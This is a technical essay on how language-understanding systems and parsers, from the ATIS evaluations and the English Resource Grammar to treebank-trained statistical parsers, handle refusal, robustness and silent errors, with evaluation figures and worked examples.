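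The table shows how often the typed entries gave no answer before and after the scoring rule changed. The 1992 figures come from the February test. Where a group entered two systems, the table lists both.

| Group | No answer, Feb 1992 (of 687) | No answer, Dec 1993 (of 773) | Right, Dec 1993 | Wrong, Dec 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 100 | 0 | 694 | 79 |
| BBN | 87 | 1 and 1 | 659 and 600 | 113 and 172 |
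| Carnegie Mellon (CMU) | 3 and 26 | 0 | 701 | 72 |
| MIT | 49 | 0 | 676 | 97 |
| SRI | 94 | 62 | 604 | 107 |
| Paramax, later Unisys | 254 | 172 | 440 | 161 |
| CRIM (Canada) | did not enter | 54 and 8 | 492 and 612 | 227 and 153 |

The typed entries left 12.7% of questions unanswered in February 1992 and 4.3% in December 1993. Three groups accounted for nearly all of the unanswered questions in December. Pallett and colleagues note that the sites that kept using "No Answer" were typically the "volunteers", which took part without an ARPA contract. They add that using "No Answer" would have been a good strategy under the old scoring.

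A bug caused 47 of SRI's 62 blanks. SRI found after the scoring that a "no answer" could overwrite the reply of its template matcher, which it now used as a fallback. With the bug fixed, those 47 blanks became 28 right answers and 19 wrong ones, for a total of 632 right, 126 wrong and 15 blank. This cut SRI's error from 21.9% to 18.2% under the new scoring. Under the old scoring, the error would have fallen only from 35.7% to 34.5%.

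The table doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because too much else changed at the same time. The database grew from 11 cities and 765 flights to 46 cities and 23,457 flights, and NIST drew the test questions from newly collected data. Dahl and colleagues say that variations in the test set make comparisons across years problematic. Developers had also worked on the programs for nearly two more years, and a better program has fewer doubtful answers to withhold. AT&T's fall from 100 blanks to none is weak evidence about its strategy, because in 1993 it used CMU's language-understanding system. The evaluators inferred from what developers did that the new rule caused the change.

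The inference is still reasonable. The questions do not seem to have become easier, since the lowest unweighted error on the typed test rose from 6.5% in November 1992 to 9.3% in December 1993. Harder questions would normally produce more refusals if developers left their cutoffs alone. Unlike the comparison between years, SRI's earlier experiment held the program and the questions fixed. It showed that the same program should answer more often when the scoring penalizes a blank as much as a mistake.

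The incentive to refuse also depended on a system's accuracy. CMU's best entry in February 1992, Phoenix, left only three questions unanswered and won the typed test under the double penalty. It gave 102 wrong answers against SRI's 60, but 582 right ones against SRI's 533. Without the penalty, its lead over SRI would have been seven percentage points instead of one. Because about 85% of Phoenix's answers were right, a developer had little reason to make it refuse unless its confidence score could identify the few questions it was more likely to get wrong than right.

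### Whether refusal followed the divide between rules and statistics

Phoenix was built from hand-written rules. *Recent Improvements in the CMU Spoken Language Understanding System* (Ward and Issar, 1994) describes about 70 small grammars, one for each kind of information a user might give, such as a departure city or a range of prices. A statistical speech recogniser supplied the words. The parser looked for phrases that matched any of the grammars, in any order, and skipped words that fitted none of them. It chose the interpretation that covered the most words, not counting those on an exclusion list.

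Ward and Issar later added a rejection mechanism. The parser produced no analysis if its best score fell below a threshold that depended on the length of the utterance. This resembles SRI's cutoff and has a similar weakness, because it counts words without regard to how much each one matters. One December 1993 question asked for a round trip from Los Angeles to Tacoma with a stopover in San Francisco, "not exceeding the price of three hundred dollars". The grammar did not contain "exceeding", though it could handle the same question with "not more than". In a request of 31 words, one missing word would barely lower the score. CMU's entry gave an answer to all 773 typed questions in that test.

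AT&T's program in February 1992 took the opposite approach. It learned from examples how to divide a sentence into concepts, then used hand-made tables to turn those concepts into values for a database query. *A Learning Approach to Natural Language Understanding* describes a version that rejected a question if it could match too few of the concepts to a value. On the same 687 questions in typed form, that version answered 68% correctly and 18% wrongly, and rejected 14%. With speech input, the figures were 52%, 26% and 22%. An analysis of the 121 wrong answers on the typed test found that most of the errors came from untrained parts of the system, including missing table entries.

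Refusal counts did not separate rule-based systems from statistical ones. In the official February 1992 results, one program with hand-written rules refused 3 questions and another refused 94, while AT&T's trained program refused 100. Mixed designs were also common. CRIM's best system in November 1992 used a neural network to sort questions into ten classes and passed each one to a parser built for that class. BBN presented work on statistical models of understanding at a workshop in March 1994, and neither of its entries in the December 1993 typed test refused more than one question.

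Frequent refusal did not guarantee reliable answers either. Paramax refused 254 questions in February 1992, more than any other group, but 28% of the answers it gave counted as wrong. Paramax objected that known limitations in the scoring software had caused 20 of its typed answers to be marked wrong. Even if all 20 were right, about 24% of its answers would still have been wrong. SRI refused far fewer questions, and 10% of its answers were wrong.

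METEO's grammar had to account for everything in a sentence, or the program refused it. That requirement was hard to keep for spontaneous speech, where people stop and start again. One volunteer asked for a morning flight "from milwaukee to den- to denver colorado". SRI and CMU therefore wrote rules that could succeed on part of a sentence. This made their programs more robust, but the programs no longer automatically refused sentences they could analyze only in part. SRI and CMU then had to add a score and a cutoff to decide when to refuse, and the choice of cutoff depended on how heavily errors were penalized.

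The hand-written rules also depended on the data their developers had seen. SRI developed its patterns on all the annotated ATIS data it had, and Appelt and Jackson estimated that 80% of the template matcher's failures could be fixed within the existing framework, mostly by adding a phrase or a slot. Ward and Issar reported that Phoenix had an error rate of about 4% on annotated questions from the old 11-city database, while a nearly identical version had a rate of around 18% on questions from the new one. They believed that gaps in the grammar caused the overwhelming majority of errors. To fill the gaps, they read more transcripts and added the missing words and related ones, so that seeing "Monday" led them to add the other days of the week. Dahl and colleagues, however, wrote that the larger database had caused no serious difficulties for the groups. CMU's 9.3% error in December 1993 was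 still the lowest of any typed entry, but by then its developers had worked through much of the new data.

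## Hand-written grammars on open text

METEO and the ATIS programs each dealt with a single subject. The English Resource Grammar (ERG), which linguists at Stanford University have been writing since the early 1990s, covers English much more broadly, and its developers want it to accept only well-formed sentences. A strict grammar gives the parser fewer far-fetched structures to consider, and a program that uses the same grammar to write English won't produce ungrammatical sentences. Strictness should also make a refusal meaningful, because a grammar that covered all of English and nothing else would reject a string of words only if it was not English.

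### The 2004 test

In 2004 Baldwin, Bender and colleagues measured how far the English Resource Grammar was from that ideal in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*. The grammar then had about 10,500 dictionary entries and 77 rules for joining words and phrases. Its developers had built it mainly around conversations about scheduling meetings and emails about online shopping. The researchers drew 20,000 strings at random from the written part of the British National Corpus, a large, mixed collection of British English. They call them strings because many are not full sentences.

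The grammar could handle an unknown word only if it was a number or a proper name, and any other unknown word made the parse fail. The researchers therefore converted British spellings to the American ones in the dictionary and kept only the strings in which the grammar knew every word, which were 32% of the sample. The grammar parsed 57% of these, and 83% of the parsed strings had a correct analysis. The grammar therefore parsed about 18% of the whole sample and produced a correct analysis for about 15%.

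| Outcome | Strings | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a word the grammar does not know | 13,600 | 68% |
| All words known, no parse | 2,750 | 14% |
| Parsed, but no correct analysis | 620 | 3% |
| Parsed, with a correct analysis | 3,030 | 15% |

The 620 strings in the third row are silent errors, and a program using the grammar would make more of them. The grammar produced an average of 64 analyses for strings of 10 to 20 words. A string counted as correct if an annotator could find the right analysis among these, but a program that needs a single analysis has to choose one. The ERG's developers leave this choice to a statistical model trained on annotators' past decisions, and the model can choose wrongly.

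On new text from the two subjects it was built for, the grammar usually parsed more than 80% of the input, and at least 90% of the parsed items had a correct analysis. Both figures fell on the British National Corpus, but coverage fell much further than accuracy, even though the researchers had removed every string with an unknown word. Most of the loss was therefore visible to the user as strings the grammar failed to parse.

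### What a refusal meant

Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues, in *Beauty and the Beast*, explain how they diagnosed a hand-written grammar's failures to parse text. One failed string begins "Always exercise gently to begin with, building up gradually". The annotator split it into three simple sentences and tried variants of each. "Always exercise gently" failed but "Always walk gently" parsed, so the dictionary was missing "exercise" as a verb without an object. Similar tests showed that it also lacked "to begin with" as a set phrase, "build up" without an object, and one use of "never". The string was grammatical, but because of these four gaps the grammar returned the same empty result it would return for gibberish. An undergraduate using this method could diagnose about 100 strings a day.

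The researchers diagnosed a sample of 1,190 failures. The last column of the table sorts their causes by where the problem lay.

| Cause of failure | Share of causes | Where the problem lay |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dictionary entry | 41% | Grammar |
| Missing construction | 39% | Grammar |
| Fragment, such as "Once a Catholic, always a Catholic" | 4% | Grammar |
| Mistake in preparing the text for parsing | 4% | Other software |
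| Parser reached its resource limits | 4% | Other software |
| Ungrammatical string | 6% | Text |
| Layout marks, such as "(a)" at the start of a list item | 2% | Text |

Faults in the text make up 8% of the causes. The earlier paper puts them at 11%, but its category also includes bare strings of names and numbers, such as addresses. The share of refused strings, which matters more to a user, could be higher than the share of causes, because a string could count several times for missing words and constructions but only once for being ungrammatical. If the failed strings had two causes each on average, 8% of causes would be 16% of strings. Somewhere between one refusal in twelve and one in six therefore pointed to a problem in the text, and a reader would have seen nothing wrong with the rest.

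That estimate leaves out the 13,600 strings with unknown words, which nobody diagnosed. At the lower figure of 8%, about 220 of the 6,400 strings with only known words, or 3.4%, were both faulty and refused. If the other strings were faulty at the same rate, the full sample would contain about 690 faulty strings among some 16,350 refusals, or 4%. The true share may be higher, because a misspelling often produces an unknown word.

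How well parse failure works as an error detector depends on three things: the share of strings that are faulty (f), the share of faulty strings that the grammar refuses (d), and the share of sound strings that it refuses (g). The share of refusals that point to a real fault is

f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × g)

Suppose 4% of strings are faulty, which is close to the estimate above, and the grammar refuses all of them.

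| Sound strings refused | Refusals that point to a real fault |
|---|---|
| 41% (about the 2004 level) | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 6% | 41% |
| 1% | 81% |

Even a grammar that refused only 6% of grammatical strings would refuse more grammatical strings than ungrammatical ones, because grammatical strings are so much more common. This generously assumes that the grammar refuses every ungrammatical string. Baldwin and colleagues mention that annotators can find ungrammatical strings that the grammar has wrongly analysed, but they don't give a count.

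In the 2004 test, a parse was therefore much better evidence about a string than a refusal. When the grammar parsed a string, the results included a correct analysis 83% of the time, but when it refused one, the text had a real fault perhaps 8% to 16% of the time.

### How coverage grew

By 2018 the dictionary had grown to about 40,000 words, and the set of rules for building phrases to 250. *English Resource Grammar*, the public repository of DELPH-IN, the network of research groups that maintains the grammar, reports 93.77% coverage for the 2023 release on about 100,000 items. The 57% of 2004 came from a different kind of test, so comparing the two figures does not show that the problem is nearly solved.

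The 100,000 items come from Redwoods, a treebank that the developers maintain alongside the grammar. *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018) lists the sources of a 58,000-sentence version. About half come from dialogues about meetings and hotel bookings, brochures and web pages about Norwegian tourism, and customer emails. The rest include 100 Wikipedia articles on computational linguistics, *Wall Street Journal* text and sentences for learners of English. The developers also work on these texts, and the release notes record vocabulary that they added for one test collection after another, including 43 proper names and 5 common nouns for text that a translation project had set aside as "held-out" data.

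The 93.77% is therefore closer to a trained system's score on its own training data than to its score on new text. It is a somewhat better guide to performance on new text than a training score would be, because when a sentence reveals a gap, the developers collect similar examples, good and bad, and write a rule for the whole pattern. They also acted on the 2004 results, adding about 3,000 nouns and adjectives that are frequent in the British National Corpus. A new random sample would show how much this helped.

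For the previous stable version, from 2014, Flickinger reports separately how many sentences got any analysis and how many got one that an annotator confirmed as correct.

| Text | Parsed, 2014 | Confirmed, 2014 | Parsed but not confirmed, 2014 | Confirmed, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 97% | 95% | 2% | 98% |
| Tourism | 98% | 92% | 6% | 96% |
| Meeting and hotel dialogues | 96% | 92% | 4% | 93% |
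| *Wall Street Journal* | 96% | 88% | 8% | 93% |
| Wikipedia | 92% | 80% | 12% | 89% |

In 2014 the grammar refused 8% of the Wikipedia sentences and analysed another 12% without any analysis being confirmed as correct. Some of those 12% may have had a correct analysis that the annotators never saw, because their software showed only the 500 top-ranked candidates. Even so, silent failures became a larger share of the total as coverage grew. In 2004 the grammar refused far more strings than it analysed wrongly, but ten years later, on harder texts, the two numbers were similar. A 2008 release also improved the handling of unknown words by their parts of speech, so an unknown word no longer had to stop the parser.

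Some of the later gains came from making the grammar less strict. English allows a plural noun at the start of some compounds, such as "systems analyst", but not others, such as "flowers garden". The 2014 version listed the common exceptions one by one. The 2018 version has general rules for plural and conjoined first nouns. It used these rules in 1,055 items of the treebank, many of which the older version would have failed on, but it now also accepts "flowers garden". In the formula above, such a change lowers both g, the share of sound strings refused, and d, the share of faulty strings refused.

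### Guessing words and joining fragments

Since most refusals were false alarms, developers had good reason to look for ways to answer anyway. SRI, whose ATIS program worked without full parses, also built TACITUS, a system that tried to analyse every relevant sentence completely. TACITUS took part in MUC-3, a 1991 evaluation in which fifteen groups ran their programs on 100 news reports about terrorism in Latin America. For each attack, a program had to fill in a template with details such as the date, place, victims and damage. *Robust Processing of Real-World Natural-Language Texts*, by Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, examines what TACITUS did with the first 20 reports.

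The reports contained 92 words that were not in TACITUS's dictionary. For each, the system tried to correct the spelling, then checked whether the word looked like a Hispanic surname, and finally guessed its category from its ending, with "noun" as the default. Of the 92 guesses, 45 were right, 33 were wrong but harmless, and 14 were wrong in ways that could matter. For example, it classified "panorama" as a surname and changed the verb "nears" to "near". The ERG of 2004 would have rejected nearly all such sentences, whereas TACITUS processed them as if the words had been in its dictionary.

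The parser analysed 81 of the 131 sentences, 43 of them completely correctly. Another 44 failed for reasons other than lack of time. Gaps in the grammar or dictionary caused 27 of these failures and garbled text caused 6 (14%), while the researchers couldn't find the cause of the other 11. The share of refusals caused by bad input was about the same in the ERG test.

When TACITUS failed to parse a sentence, it looked for the best sequence of clauses and phrases that it could analyse separately, preferring long ones. It found a sequence for 41 of the 44 failed sentences, with two fragments on average. The fragments covered 88% of the words and word endings. In 37% of these sentences every fragment was correct, compared with 53% of normally parsed sentences that were completely correct.

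One report said the day's attacks came after Shining Path attacks "during which least 10 buses were burned". The parser rejected the sentence because "at" was missing, one of the few refusals caused by a writer's error. TACITUS kept everything before "during" as one fragment and everything from "10 buses" onwards as another, and dropped the three words between them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a later stage of the program could often work out the lost connection. But the report had given ten buses as a minimum, and the second fragment gives ten as the number. None of the template slots they list would show that this figure came from a sentence the parser had rejected.

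That later stage could not refuse a sentence either. It interpreted each sentence by finding the smallest set of assumptions that, together with the program's stored facts, would imply it. If no stored fact was relevant, it assumed the whole sentence, so it always produced some interpretation. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as performance that "degrades gracefully", and the method does extract partial information where a stricter one would extract none. It also accounted for 124 of the 269 mistakes they found in the templates. For example, the program lacked the fact that "bishop" is a profession, and it could classify "damage to the economy" as a terrorist incident. They had no version of the program without these repairs, so they could not measure what the repairs added overall.

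In the full evaluation, TACITUS found 25% of the correct answers, and 48% of the answers it gave were right. On 100 reports that SRI had used during development, it found 37%, and 53% of its answers were right. The share of answers it found was therefore about a third lower on new reports about the same subject.

### Skipping words and falling back to phrases

OVIS, a Dutch telephone service for public transport information, first used "concept spotting", which picks out useful phrases and ignores the words between them, much as CMU's ATIS program did. In *Robust Grammatical Analysis for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, van Noord, Bouma and colleagues replaced this method with a grammar of complete Dutch sentences that uses phrases only when a full parse is not available.

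The speech recogniser passes the parser a graph of possible words, each with a score for how well it fits the sound. The parser looks for phrases of any kind anywhere in this graph. The program then looks for the best path from the beginning of the utterance to the end, made up of analysed phrases and skipped words. In the simplest version, it chooses the path with the fewest skipped words, breaking ties by the fewest phrases and then by the best fit to the sound. A full parse skips nothing and counts as a single phrase, so the program chooses one whenever it exists.

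A caller who wants to go from Assen to Amsterdam might stumble and say "Ik wil van van Assen naar Amsterdam", repeating "van" ("from"). The grammar cannot analyse the whole sentence, but the parser still finds "van Assen" ("from Assen") and "naar Amsterdam" ("to Amsterdam"). Skipping the first three words and keeping those two phrases gives the service the origin and the destination, which are all it needs. The version that van Noord and colleagues tested weighs the number of skips and phrases against the acoustic evidence and the likelihood of each three-word sequence, so grammar no longer has absolute priority.

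Van Noord and colleagues tested their system on 1,000 new utterances. It recovered exactly the right meaning for 95.7% of them from a correct transcript and for 82.0% from the speech recogniser's output. A statistical module from the same research programme scored 93.0% and 74.9%. The utterances averaged only about three words, and van Noord and colleagues note that ambiguity in the language itself hardly mattered in this application. Most of the errors came from the recogniser.

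The number of skipped words and fragments is a measure of how much trouble the parser had, but the program used it only to choose a path and passed the travel request to the next component without any such warning. Callers who listened carefully could still catch errors the parser had missed, because the service could repeat what it had understood, as in "So you want to travel from Amsterdam to Groningen?", and a caller could reply "No, to Assen".

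Skipping words is more dangerous when nobody repeats the result back to the user. In Dutch, "niet naar Assen" means "not to Assen", so a parser that skipped "niet" would take Assen as the caller's destination. The preference for skipping few words makes this error unlikely when the recogniser has detected "niet", but it cannot help if the recogniser missed the word. METEO's developers had refused to let their program skip words because of the same danger.

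### Loosening the rules

Joining fragments works badly when the gap is deep inside a sentence. *Constraining robust constructions for broad-coverage parsing with precision grammars* (Cramer and Zhang, 2010) gives the example "John ran the marathon yesterday", parsed with a grammar that lists "run" only as a verb without an object. A fragment method would connect "John" to "ran" and leave the rest in pieces, even though the grammar allows "yesterday" to modify a verb.

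Cramer and Zhang added rules to a German grammar that let a verb phrase absorb a neighbouring piece without giving it any function. In the example, such a rule lets the verb phrase absorb "the marathon", after which the normal rules can attach "yesterday" and "John". Rules this loose could fit almost any sentence together in many ways, so Cramer and Zhang gave them a large penalty, which made the parser try the strict rules first, and limited the number of steps the parser could spend on each stretch of the sentence. If the loosened rules also failed, the parser joined fragments.

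The parser's coverage of 2,500 sentences from a German treebank rose from 60.0% with the strict rules to 78.6% with the loosened ones and 98.5% when fragments were also allowed. Precision, the share of grammatical links in the output that were correct, fell only from 80.1% to 77.7% and then 74.7%. But these averages include the sentences that the strict grammar could already handle. Precision and recall, the share of correct links that the parser found, together show how good the added output was. The table gives the number of links per 100 in the treebank's analysis.

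| Method | Right links | Wrong links | Share right among the links added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 38.9 | 9.7 | 80% |
| Plus loosened rules | 53.8 | 15.4 | 72% |
| Plus joined fragments | 61.3 | 20.8 | 58% |

The added links get less reliable with each step, assuming that the loosened rules leave the strict analyses alone, as the penalty is meant to ensure. This is graceful degradation, but a user who sees only the combined output cannot tell a link with an 80% chance of being right from one with a 58% chance. The order of the repairs also matters. Joining fragments straight after the strict rules would have added 14.7 right links and 8.2 wrong ones, while the loosened rules added 14.9 right and 5.8 wrong. Ailomaa and colleagues also found that loosening rules worked better than joining fragments.

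In Cramer and Zhang's parser, each loosened rule marks the structure it builds with a feature called ROBUST, which stops the parser from applying two such rules in a row. A program that reads the full tree could use that mark as a warning, and could grade the warning by the length of what the rule absorbed. Cramer and Zhang noticed that the parse was usually reasonable when the rule absorbed something short, such as a noun phrase, and poor when it absorbed something long. Many programs receive only the list of grammatical links, however, and the mark is lost there because a loosened rule adds no link of its own. Cramer and Zhang were not trying to preserve a warning; they write that a parser "should always return a reasonable output".

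The ERG's developers were more cautious. Baldwin and colleagues argued that the grammar should stay strict and that the system around it should handle bad input. The 2018 release added a robust parsing mode and support for "bridging" rules, but left the bridging rules off by default.

The ERG also has mal-rules, which its developers wrote for grammar checking. Each one describes a particular mistake, so that the parser can analyse a sentence containing it while identifying the mistake. This is more useful than a refusal because the user learns what is wrong and still gets an analysis. But somebody has to think of each mistake in advance. Menzel observed that this approach works for common spelling errors, hesitations in speech and the typical errors of beginners in a foreign language, but cannot keep up with all the ways people depart from the rules.

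### Menzel's objection to detecting errors first

Most of these repairs begin when the strict grammar fails. Menzel called this "post mortem" analysis. He explained that loosened rules allow too many extra structures for a parser to use them on every sentence, so developers had to reserve them for sentences that had already failed. He objected that people do not work this way, since they find it easier to interpret a faulty sentence than to detect the fault. In his view, robustness should follow from the way a parser normally works.

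His alternative gives every rule a penalty between 0 and 1. Each time a reading breaks a rule, its score is multiplied by that rule's penalty, so only a penalty of 0 rules the reading out. His small German grammar has a penalty of 0.1 if subject and verb disagree in number, 0.3 if the subject follows the verb, 0.1 if an animal is not the one eating, and 0.7 if a plant is not the thing eaten. German allows the object to come first, so "Gras fressen Pferde" (word for word, "grass eat horses") is a correct way to say that horses eat grass. The table shows the product of the penalties for the two main readings of three sentences. Menzel's program eliminated readings step by step instead, but it selected the same readings.

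| Sentence | Reading | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gras fressen Pferde | Horses eat grass | 0.3 | **0.3** |
| | Grass eats horses | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Gras fressen Pferd (plural verb, one horse) | The horse eats grass | 0.3 × 0.1 | **0.03** |
| | Grass eats the horse | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Geld fressen Auto (plural verb, one car) | The car eats money | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 |
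| | Money eats the car | 0.1 | **0.1** |

The parser never has to report an error, and it handles the missing plural in the second sentence without any special procedure. Menzel accepted that gaps in the rules could lead it to "an odd interpretation" but stressed that it would not break down entirely. He had tried the method only on toy examples and said it still needed testing at a realistic scale.

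Rejecting low-scoring parses would not be a safe replacement for the lost refusal, even though the faulty second sentence scores a tenth as much as the correct first one. Suppose the writer of the third sentence meant "Geld fressen Autos", a figurative way of saying that cars eat money, and left off the final "s". The parser handles the correct version as intended, but without the "s" it parses the sentence as saying that money eats the car. This wrong reading scores 0.1, while the right reading of the horse sentence scores 0.03, so any threshold that rejected the wrong reading would also reject the right one.

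## Parsers trained on the Wall Street Journal and tested on other text

Menzel chose the penalties in his small German grammar himself, but most researchers who built parsers in the 1990s estimated such numbers from treebanks. For English they mainly used the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, about 40,000 newspaper sentences whose structure annotators had marked. A parser trained on it almost always returns a tree, so its users lose even the unreliable warning they would get when a strict grammar rejects a sentence. They do get a probability for each tree, which seems usable as a warning instead.

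### Learning rule probabilities by counting

A training program reads the grammar rules off the annotated trees and counts them. Its estimate for each rule is

P(rule) = c(rule) / c(phrase type)

where c(rule) is the number of times the rule occurs and c(phrase type) is the number of phrases of the kind it builds. If a treebank contains 10,000 verb phrases, and 3,000 of them consist of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, that rule gets a probability of 0.3. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, including the ones that supply the words. The parser returns the tree with the highest product.

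Suppose a very small treebank has produced this grammar:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sentence = noun phrase + verb phrase | 1 |
| Noun phrase = "the" + noun | 0.8 |
| Noun phrase = noun phrase + prepositional phrase | 0.2 |
| Verb phrase = verb + noun phrase | 0.7 |
| Verb phrase = verb + noun phrase + prepositional phrase | 0.3 |
| Prepositional phrase = "with" + noun phrase | 1 |

Among the nouns, "bank" and "company" each have a probability of 0.1, "debt" has 0.05, and "sandwich" and "moon" each have 0.0001. Among the verbs, "bought" has 0.1 and "audited" has 0.001.

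"The bank bought the company with the debt" has two trees. If "with the debt" belongs to "the company", the bank acquired a company that owed money. If it belongs to "bought", the bank used the debt to pay. The first tree uses two rules with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.14. The second uses one rule with probability 0.3 in their place. The trees are otherwise the same, so the parser returns the second, more probable tree.

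Working parsers make finer distinctions. Bikel's *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model* examines a design by Michael Collins that also estimates how likely each word is given the word it depends on, such as "debt" given "with". Training on 39,832 Wall Street Journal sentences produced 727,930 different contexts, of which 401,447 occurred only once. When a context has little data, the parser falls back on a more general one. This form of smoothing lets the parser score nearly any string of words.

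### The probability that the parser discards

The share of a sentence's probability that belongs to one tree is

P(tree | sentence) = P(tree) / P(sentence)

where P(sentence) is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentence's trees. The table applies this to the sentence about the bank and to a nonsensical one.

| Sentence | Tree | P(tree) | P(tree given the sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank bought the company with the debt | The company has the debt | 0.0000036 | 32% |
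| | The bank pays with the debt | 0.0000077 | 68% |
| The sandwich audited the moon | The only tree | 0.0000000000045 | 100% |

The second sentence is about 2.5 million times less probable than the first, but the grammar allows only one tree for it, so that tree gets 100%. The percentage in the last column measures how ambiguous a sentence is under the grammar. Anyone who read it as a confidence score would trust the parser more on the nonsense sentence than on the news sentence.

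P(sentence) does reflect that something is odd, but it is the same for every tree of a given sentence, so dividing by it never changes which tree is most probable. When the parser chooses the best tree, it therefore discards the one number that might have been used to flag the problem.

As with the word-pair model that confused "your" and "you're", restoring that number would not help much, because ordinary sentences also get tiny probabilities. In the toy grammar, "The bank bought the company" has a probability of 0.00045, and adding "with the debt" makes it about 40 times smaller. If each further phrase lowered the probability as much, a sensible sentence of 20 words would be about as improbable as the audit of the moon. The sentences in Bikel's training set average nearly 24 words. Rare words also lower the probability. "The bank bought the sandwich" makes sense, but it is a thousand times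 less probable than the same sentence with "company".

### Scores for odd sentences

In *Treebank Parsing and Knowledge of Language*, Fong and Berwick report results from a reimplementation of Collins's parser trained on the Wall Street Journal. The parser's best tree for the ungrammatical "The children amused" was over 200 times more probable than its best tree for "The circus amused the children", because the ungrammatical sentence was shorter. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities were −21.0 and −26.4.

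Rare words did not even lower the score consistently. "The circus affected the children" scored −31.0, which makes it about a hundred times less probable than the version with "amused", although "affected" occurs 62 times in the training data and "amused" only once. The parser groups all words that occur fewer than six times as "unknown", and this group is so large that it is more probable than many words the parser knows. By Bikel's count, about three quarters of the 44,113 different words in the training data fall into this group. A text full of unfamiliar words could therefore score higher than it should.

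Fong and Berwick removed the effects of length and vocabulary by putting the same five words in six different orders.

| Word order | Correct English question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bill will solve which problem? | Yes | −41.1 |
| Bill solve which will problem? | No | −53.3 |
| Which problem Bill will solve? | No | −53.4 |
| Bill solve which problem will? | No | −56.7 |
| Which problem will Bill solve? | Yes | −56.9 |
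| Which problem Bill solve will? | No | −62.3 |

The normal way to ask the question came fifth, behind three ungrammatical orders. The parser still gave the last order a complete tree, in which it reclassified "will" as a noun, as in a dead person's will. When Fong and Berwick forced it to keep "will" as an auxiliary verb, the score dropped further, to −64.7, so the parser's own scoring favored the noun. A program that received this tree would get an ordinary noun where the writer had misplaced a verb.

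### Moving away from the newspaper

In 1997 Sekine, in *The Domain Dependence of Parsing*, tested how much a grammar depends on the kind of text it was trained on. He used the Brown corpus, a collection of American writing in 15 genres, for which the Penn Treebank also supplies trees. He took four genres of non-fiction and four of fiction and parsed each genre with four grammars learned from roughly equal amounts of text. One grammar came from the same genre, one from all eight genres, one from non-fiction and one from fiction. A general dictionary supplemented the words from each training set, so unknown words had little effect on the results.

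Scorers compare a parser's tree with the annotators' tree bracket by bracket, a bracket being a stretch of words with a label such as "noun phrase". Precision and recall are based on correct brackets, as they were on correct links for Cramer and Zhang's parser. On press reports, the grammar learned from press reports had a recall of 66.6% and a precision of 64.1%, while the fiction grammar had 62.2% and 59.3%. Using the non-fiction grammar on romance stories also lowered each measure by about four points. The best grammar for a genre always came from that genre or from the same half of the corpus, fiction or non-fiction, and never from the mixture of all eight genres.

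The reason is that genres use the same grammar rules at different rates. In press reports, the most frequent rule builds a prepositional phrase and accounted for 8.4% of all rule uses. In romance stories, the most frequent rule turns a single pronoun into a noun phrase and accounted for 9.5%, but it was not among the top five in press reports. A grammar trained on one genre therefore assigns the wrong probabilities to rules in the other, even when it contains every rule it needs.

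More text from other domains was a poor substitute for text from the domain being parsed. Sekine trained a grammar on 24 samples of press reports, each about 2,000 words long, and needed about 92 samples of mixed non-fiction to match it. About a quarter of those 92 were press reports, so the rest had added almost nothing. Sekine concluded that developers should prepare a grammar for each domain.

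Gildea (2001) asked the same question about a parser trained on the Wall Street Journal in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*. The table gives the results as McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) report them in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*. They are F scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R).

| Training text | Test text | F score |
|---|---|---|
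| Wall Street Journal | Wall Street Journal | 86.4 |
| Wall Street Journal | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| Both | Brown | 84.3 |

The newspaper parser scored 5.8 points lower on the Brown corpus than on newspaper text, but only part of that drop was due to the mismatch between training and test text. A parser trained on Brown text still scored 2.4 points lower on Brown than the newspaper parser did on newspaper text, perhaps because Brown text is harder to parse or because its treebank is smaller. The other 3.4 points were lost by training on newspaper text instead of Brown text. Adding the whole newspaper treebank to the Brown training data raised the score on Brown by only 0.3 points, which fits Sekine's finding about other kinds of text.

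Gildea also tested whether the parser's accuracy depended on word pairs, since those statistics could easily be specific to business news. Bikel reports that removing all word-pair statistics from an approximate copy of Collins's parser reduced its accuracy by only 0.5%. Gildea thought that any particular pair was too rare in the training data to be useful. Bikel's earlier measurement was consistent with this, since the parser could use word-pair statistics for only 1.49% of its estimates. But that count included all the trees the parser considered and abandoned. For the trees it finally chose, the share was 28.8%. The parser did use the pairs, but they made little difference because the estimates were nearly the same with and without the second word.

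That holds on average, but a single training example can still decide a particular case. In "Herman mixed the milk with the water", Fong and Berwick's parser attached "with the water" to "the milk", as if the milk already had water in it. With "milk" and "water" swapped, it correctly attached the phrase to the verb. They traced the difference to a sentence about a company that had tested "a milk with 4% butterfat", the only one of the 39,832 training sentences that showed how to attach a "with" phrase after "milk". When they deleted "with 4% butterfat" and retrained the parser, it attached "with the water" correctly. A rule-writer could find such a mistake in the grammar, but this one came from the training data.

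### Better methods with the same annotated trees

McClosky and colleagues started from Eugene Charniak's stronger parser, which scored 89.7 on the Wall Street Journal and 82.9 on the Brown corpus. They tried to improve its Brown score without using any parse trees from Brown.

Their first method was reranking. The parser produces its 50 most probable trees for a sentence, and a second model reorders them using more than a million detailed features that the parser could not easily include. The second method was self-training. They ran the reranking parser on articles from the *Los Angeles Times* and added the top-ranked tree for each sentence to the training set, as if annotators had drawn it. Nobody corrected these trees, so the parser was trained partly on its own errors.

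| Training text | Brown score, parser alone | Brown score, with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| Wall Street Journal and 2.5 million machine-parsed sentences | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Brown | 86.7 | 88.4 |

With both methods, a parser that had seen no annotated Brown text came within 0.6 points of one trained on it. This weakens the claim that trained parsers depend on examples from the domain they will work in. McClosky and colleagues think the extra sentences filled gaps in the newspaper model, so the parser still needed more text. It used over 60 times as many sentences as the annotators had marked, but these were raw newspaper text, which is easy to obtain.

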